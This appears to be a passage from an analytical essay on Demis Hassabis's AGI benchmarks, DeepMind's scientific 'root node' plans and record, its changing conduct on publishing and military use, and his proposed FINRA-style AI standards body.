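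The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, since Zahavy expected AI to master deduction. But they make it harder to separate deduction from the leap he has in mind. A long proof requires AI to invent new intermediate ideas, which looks at least a little like making that leap.

### Whether he raised the bar

The case that Hassabis raised the bar is fairly strong. Nobel committees give out science prizes every year, often for a method or an experiment, whereas a theory like general relativity comes along perhaps once in a century. Einstein's own Nobel prize was for explaining the photoelectric effect, not for relativity. The role of the signpost has also changed. In 2019 a great discovery was one of several signs "on the way" to AGI, but in February 2026 Hassabis called the Einstein test "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". Kantrowitz reports in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*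 that in January 2026 Hassabis put protein folding, the work that had won him a Nobel prize, on the list of achievements that would not be enough.

However, he did not change his demands in response to what AI had just achieved. He had mentioned "true creativity" in 2019, and he asked for a new theory in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In July 2025 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI might eventually solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, but that posing a good conjecture would still be far harder. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came sixteen months later. He has wanted much the same kind of achievement since 2022, and it is a fair reading of what he told Fry, but he now wants a larger achievement and gives it more weight.

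A strict test also suits Hassabis commercially. According to 程, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared in September 2026 that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Hassabis can reply that no rival has passed his test. But DeepMind has to pass the same test, and he would find it hard to drop now.

Hassabis would not call a system AGI just for passing the Einstein test. He told readers of his piece with Manyika that he would want several such feats before considering a system a candidate for AGI, followed by an exhaustive search for flaws. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw.

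At Davos, Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a system able to do everything on his list, which includes new physics, new genres of art and the physical skill of an athlete, would really be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans had done these things. But no one person has done all of them, so an AI that met the full list would be more versatile than anyone who has ever lived.

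## What DeepMind wanted AGI for, and what became of the plan

DeepMind's plan was to solve intelligence first and then everything else. When Fry asked what "everything" meant, Hassabis said he kept a working list of one to two dozen "root node" problems. The name comes from tree diagrams, in which every branch leads back to the root. He wouldn't give her the list, but he worked through one example.

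He believed in the plan because of what human intelligence had already done. In DeepMind's transcript, he imagines telling hunter-gatherers that people would one day build Manhattan and fly there from London. Their descendants did both with what he calls "our monkey brains", so he thought that with AGI as a tool, almost anything the laws of physics allow might be possible. But his example also weakens his argument, because human brains have changed little since hunter-gatherer times, so intelligence alone can't explain how people came to build Manhattan. It also took accumulated knowledge, capital and cooperation among millions of strangers. AGI could add to the knowledge quickly, but it's less clear that it would bring about the cooperation.

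### From cheap energy to fresh water

Hassabis's example starts with cheap, abundant clean energy, which might come from fusion, much better solar panels and batteries, or room-temperature superconductors. He thought the cost of energy was what held desalination back, and told Fry that solving energy would "automatically solve the water access problem". Poor countries could then afford to get much of their fresh water from the sea, as Israel already does.

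The usual engineering figures support only part of this. A modern plant forces seawater through a membrane, using about 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per cubic metre. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity costs 30 cents, often a third to a half of the cost of the water. Free electricity would therefore cut the cost by half at most, because the plant, the membranes and the pipes would still cost money.

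A person who uses 100 litres a day needs about 37 cubic metres a year. Desalinating that much takes about 110 kWh of electricity, which costs about $11. For a household without a tap, the bigger obstacle is often that it has no pipe and no utility to maintain one. Distance from the sea matters too, since lifting a cubic metre of water by 1,000 metres takes another 2.7 kWh even with a perfect pump. Cheap energy would make more difference to farming, which uses far more water and can't pay much for it. Hassabis acknowledged that desalination technology might also need to improve.

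He hoped DeepMind would contribute new materials, found by a system like AlphaZero. He imagined a battery that was 50% more efficient, cost a tenth as much and lasted ten times as long. The last two figures matter most because together they would cut the cost of storing each kWh to about a hundredth, ignoring interest. Lithium-ion batteries already return about 90% of the energy put into them, so by efficiency he may have meant energy stored per kilogram.

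He also imagined a solar material twice as efficient as existing ones. Ordinary panels convert a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, and a cell made from a single material can't convert much more than 33%. Doubling the efficiency of ordinary panels would therefore require cells with several layers. Such cells exist, but they cost too much for most roofs.

### Better technology or better behaviour

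Hassabis's optimism about the future depended on AI. He told Fry that society needed an exponential improvement in either human behaviour, with "more cooperation, less selfishness", or technology to deal with problems such as climate change and inequality. He saw little sign of better behaviour in the politics of 2019, so he wanted to "double down on a technical solution", though he added that people should try both.

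This is a good argument about climate change. Countries struggle to agree on cutting emissions because each pays for its own cuts while all share the benefit. Once clean power is cheaper than coal, even a selfish government has a reason to build it. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since 2019, mostly because Chinese factories made them in enormous numbers, with little help from AI.

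It works less well for inequality, because a technology can create wealth without anyone sharing it. Hassabis accepted this in the same interview, saying society would have to decide how the benefits of AI "accrue to different people" and make sure the result was fair.

The argument fails for AI because more powerful AI increases the reward for racing ahead of everyone else, whereas cheaper clean energy makes a climate agreement easier to keep. Hassabis also wanted scientists, regulators and the public to agree on rules for AI within a decade. His plan for solving problems where cooperation had failed therefore required cooperation on AI, even though rivals in the field have strong reasons to compete.

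By December 2025 Hassabis was worried about this himself. In the Versolexis transcript, he told Fry that geopolitical tensions seemed to make cooperation "harder than ever", and gave climate change as an example of how hard it is to reach agreement. He hoped that people who used AI products would feel the products' growing power and that governments would then respond. If that didn't happen, he thought a "medium-sized" accident might serve as a warning.

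### Progress on the root nodes

AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's clearest success. In December 2025 Hassabis called it the proof that root node problems could be solved this way. DeepMind released the predicted protein structures in a free database. When the Nobel committee announced the chemistry prize in October 2024, it said there were more than two million users in 190 countries. Biologists can now look up in minutes a protein structure that might once have taken years to determine, although many still check the important ones by experiment.

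AlphaFold is a specialised system, so its success didn't depend on AGI. DeepMind's slogan put solving intelligence before everything else, but the company solved its most famous scientific problem without doing that first. Hassabis told Fry in 2025 that he had always intended to branch off useful tools along the way. That makes the plan more practical than the slogan and weakens the case for hurrying towards AGI for the sake of science.

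DeepMind is still working on fusion. The most common reactor design, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in a ring. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a system that learned to control the magnets of a research tokamak. By December 2025 DeepMind had deepened its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that Hassabis considered probably the closest of the tokamak start-ups to a viable reactor. DeepMind was to help it contain the plasma and perhaps design materials. But no fusion plant supplies a power grid yet, and a plant would also have to be cheap to build to help with desalination.

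DeepMind has produced more in materials science, though nothing like the battery he described. In November 2023 it announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the results in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even when a predicted crystal is stable, someone still has to make it, measure its properties and manufacture it cheaply. Two years after GNoME, Hassabis was still saying he would like to develop better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor.

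Drug discovery has moved to Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. It has partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and its software has improved a great deal, but it has no approved drug. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he was aiming for the end of 2026. Trials usually take years, and most drugs that enter them fail, so better predictions of how molecules bind won't quickly lead to cures.

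### What he said about DeepMind's conduct

#### Publishing

"We've always published everything we've done," Hassabis told Fry. He thought peer review was the right way to do science and that the whole field moved faster when people shared ideas. He wasn't very worried about competitors, because DeepMind should already be one or two ideas further on by the time it published.

DeepMind no longer works like this. In May 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 in Nature without the code, which it released to academics six months later, after many scientists had protested. In April 2025 current and former researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was reluctant to publish work that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to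 publishing and contributing to the wider research community.

The one reason Hassabis gave Fry for publishing less was that bad actors might misuse an algorithm. But the newspaper's account was mainly about competition, the reason he had played down in 2019. His earlier view depended on DeepMind being comfortably ahead, and it no longer was after ChatGPT came out. Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built its products on it.

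#### Staying small

Hassabis also said DeepMind was "going to stay relatively small" and would have to choose its problems carefully. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team, backed by Google's computing power, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reported. Hassabis had given much the same reason for selling DeepMind to Google.

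A year later, Pichai announced another reorganisation in *Building for our AI future* (2024), which moved more of Google's model-building into DeepMind to improve "velocity and execution". By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), in which Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google". In that role, DeepMind is almost the opposite of a small laboratory choosing its problems carefully, though the research Hassabis wanted to do may have needed the money that came with it.

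#### Military use and surveillance

Hassabis said DeepMind had committed itself to avoiding applications in weapons and surveillance, and "certainly wouldn't do it ourselves". Google's 2018 AI principles also ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

Google removed that list of forbidden uses on 4 February 2025. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in its new principles. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff.

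Hassabis had told Fry that "things like military" were off limits, and he made no exception for an army's office work, though that is very different from guiding missiles. Google has abandoned this statement more plainly than any other he made about conduct. His argument about democracies may be right, but rivalry between states was not new in 2025, and he made no exception for it in 2019.

#### Understanding the networks

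DeepMind had a project called "virtual brain analytics" in 2019. Neuroscientists scan people's brains during a task to see which parts become active, and Hassabis wanted to do the same with artificial neural networks. He expected a better understanding of these networks within a few years, and hoped this project and mathematical proofs would help provide it.

Researchers now have much better tools. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break down a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. DeepMind released a large collection of these autoencoders for its Gemma models in 2024. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that the autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. By the end of that year the team had moved from trying to explain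 whole networks to more practical problems.

The models have also grown faster than the tools have improved. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis wrote that advances at the frontier "are outpacing our understanding of the technology". He wanted laboratories to keep their models' written reasoning readable. This is useful but falls well short of a brain scan, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, for example that a tiny change to an image won't change its label, but they have no comparable proof that a large language model will behave as intended.

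#### Leading in order to be heard

Hassabis told Fry that DeepMind had to be a technical leader or nobody would listen to it on ethics, and that it was in the lead "for the moment". By August 2026 it had fallen behind. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, and several top researchers had left, including one of Gemini's leaders.

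People still listened to him when he proposed a standards body for AI that July. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed it within a week, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). This only partly refutes him, since he had also said that being "close to the forefront" was enough, and Google was still close.

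The trouble with his argument is that every laboratory can use it. If each has to be near the front of AI development to have a say on safety, each has a good reason to build more powerful systems, and together they create the race that makes safety harder.

### The race and the standards body

In December 2025 Fry reminded Hassabis of his recent remark that, if he had got his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer". She asked whether the faster route had lost something. "I think we lost and gained something," he said. He had originally planned to approach AGI in small steps, study each system carefully and release scientific tools along the way. Instead, he said, chatbots had created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and even countries, which made rigorous science harder. But they had also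 brought in much more money and given the public access to AI only a few months behind the frontier.

By the following summer, Hassabis was asking for outside rules. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. In an essay of 14 July, he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision.

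The body would set benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier, and update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Smaller models from universities and start-ups would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

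The proposal has weaknesses. The industry would supply most of the money and help write the first tests, although Hassabis wanted independent experts on the board and, eventually, secret tests that developers couldn't train for. The review would come just before release, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone else examined it. He didn't explain what would trigger a slowdown or what would happen to a laboratory that refused. But he had at least recognised that better technology wasn't enough. He was confident that researchers could solve the technical risks given enough time, but a slowdown to give them that time would need rivals to cooperate.

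Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted his plan with that of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model. Hassabis's plan had the advantage of speed, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay that the White House was reviewing a proposal along the same lines.

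That effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By then the three companies were working on a body of their own. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI credited Hassabis with the idea. The companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their plan therefore left out what gives FINRA its authority, which is that it answers to a federal agency and brokers can't simply ignore it. Nor did the plan yet include any stated enforcement powers.

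Congress has since moved closer to Amodei's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the biggest gap in Hassabis's scheme. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time AGI could be only months away on Hassabis's latest estimate. None of the bills has become law.

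Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and its Gemini models. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what came next. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, linked his departure to the laboratory's problems, and Pichai also mentioned areas where DeepMind needed to improve in his message. Both explanations may be true, since a chief executive who spends much of his time on global policy has less time to deal with a delayed model.

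He kept his job at Isomorphic and told staff he would put more effort into it. He still thinks improving human health is the most important use of AI, and he wants the company to help "finally cure diseases like cancer", which is the work he had wanted to do before the chatbots arrived.
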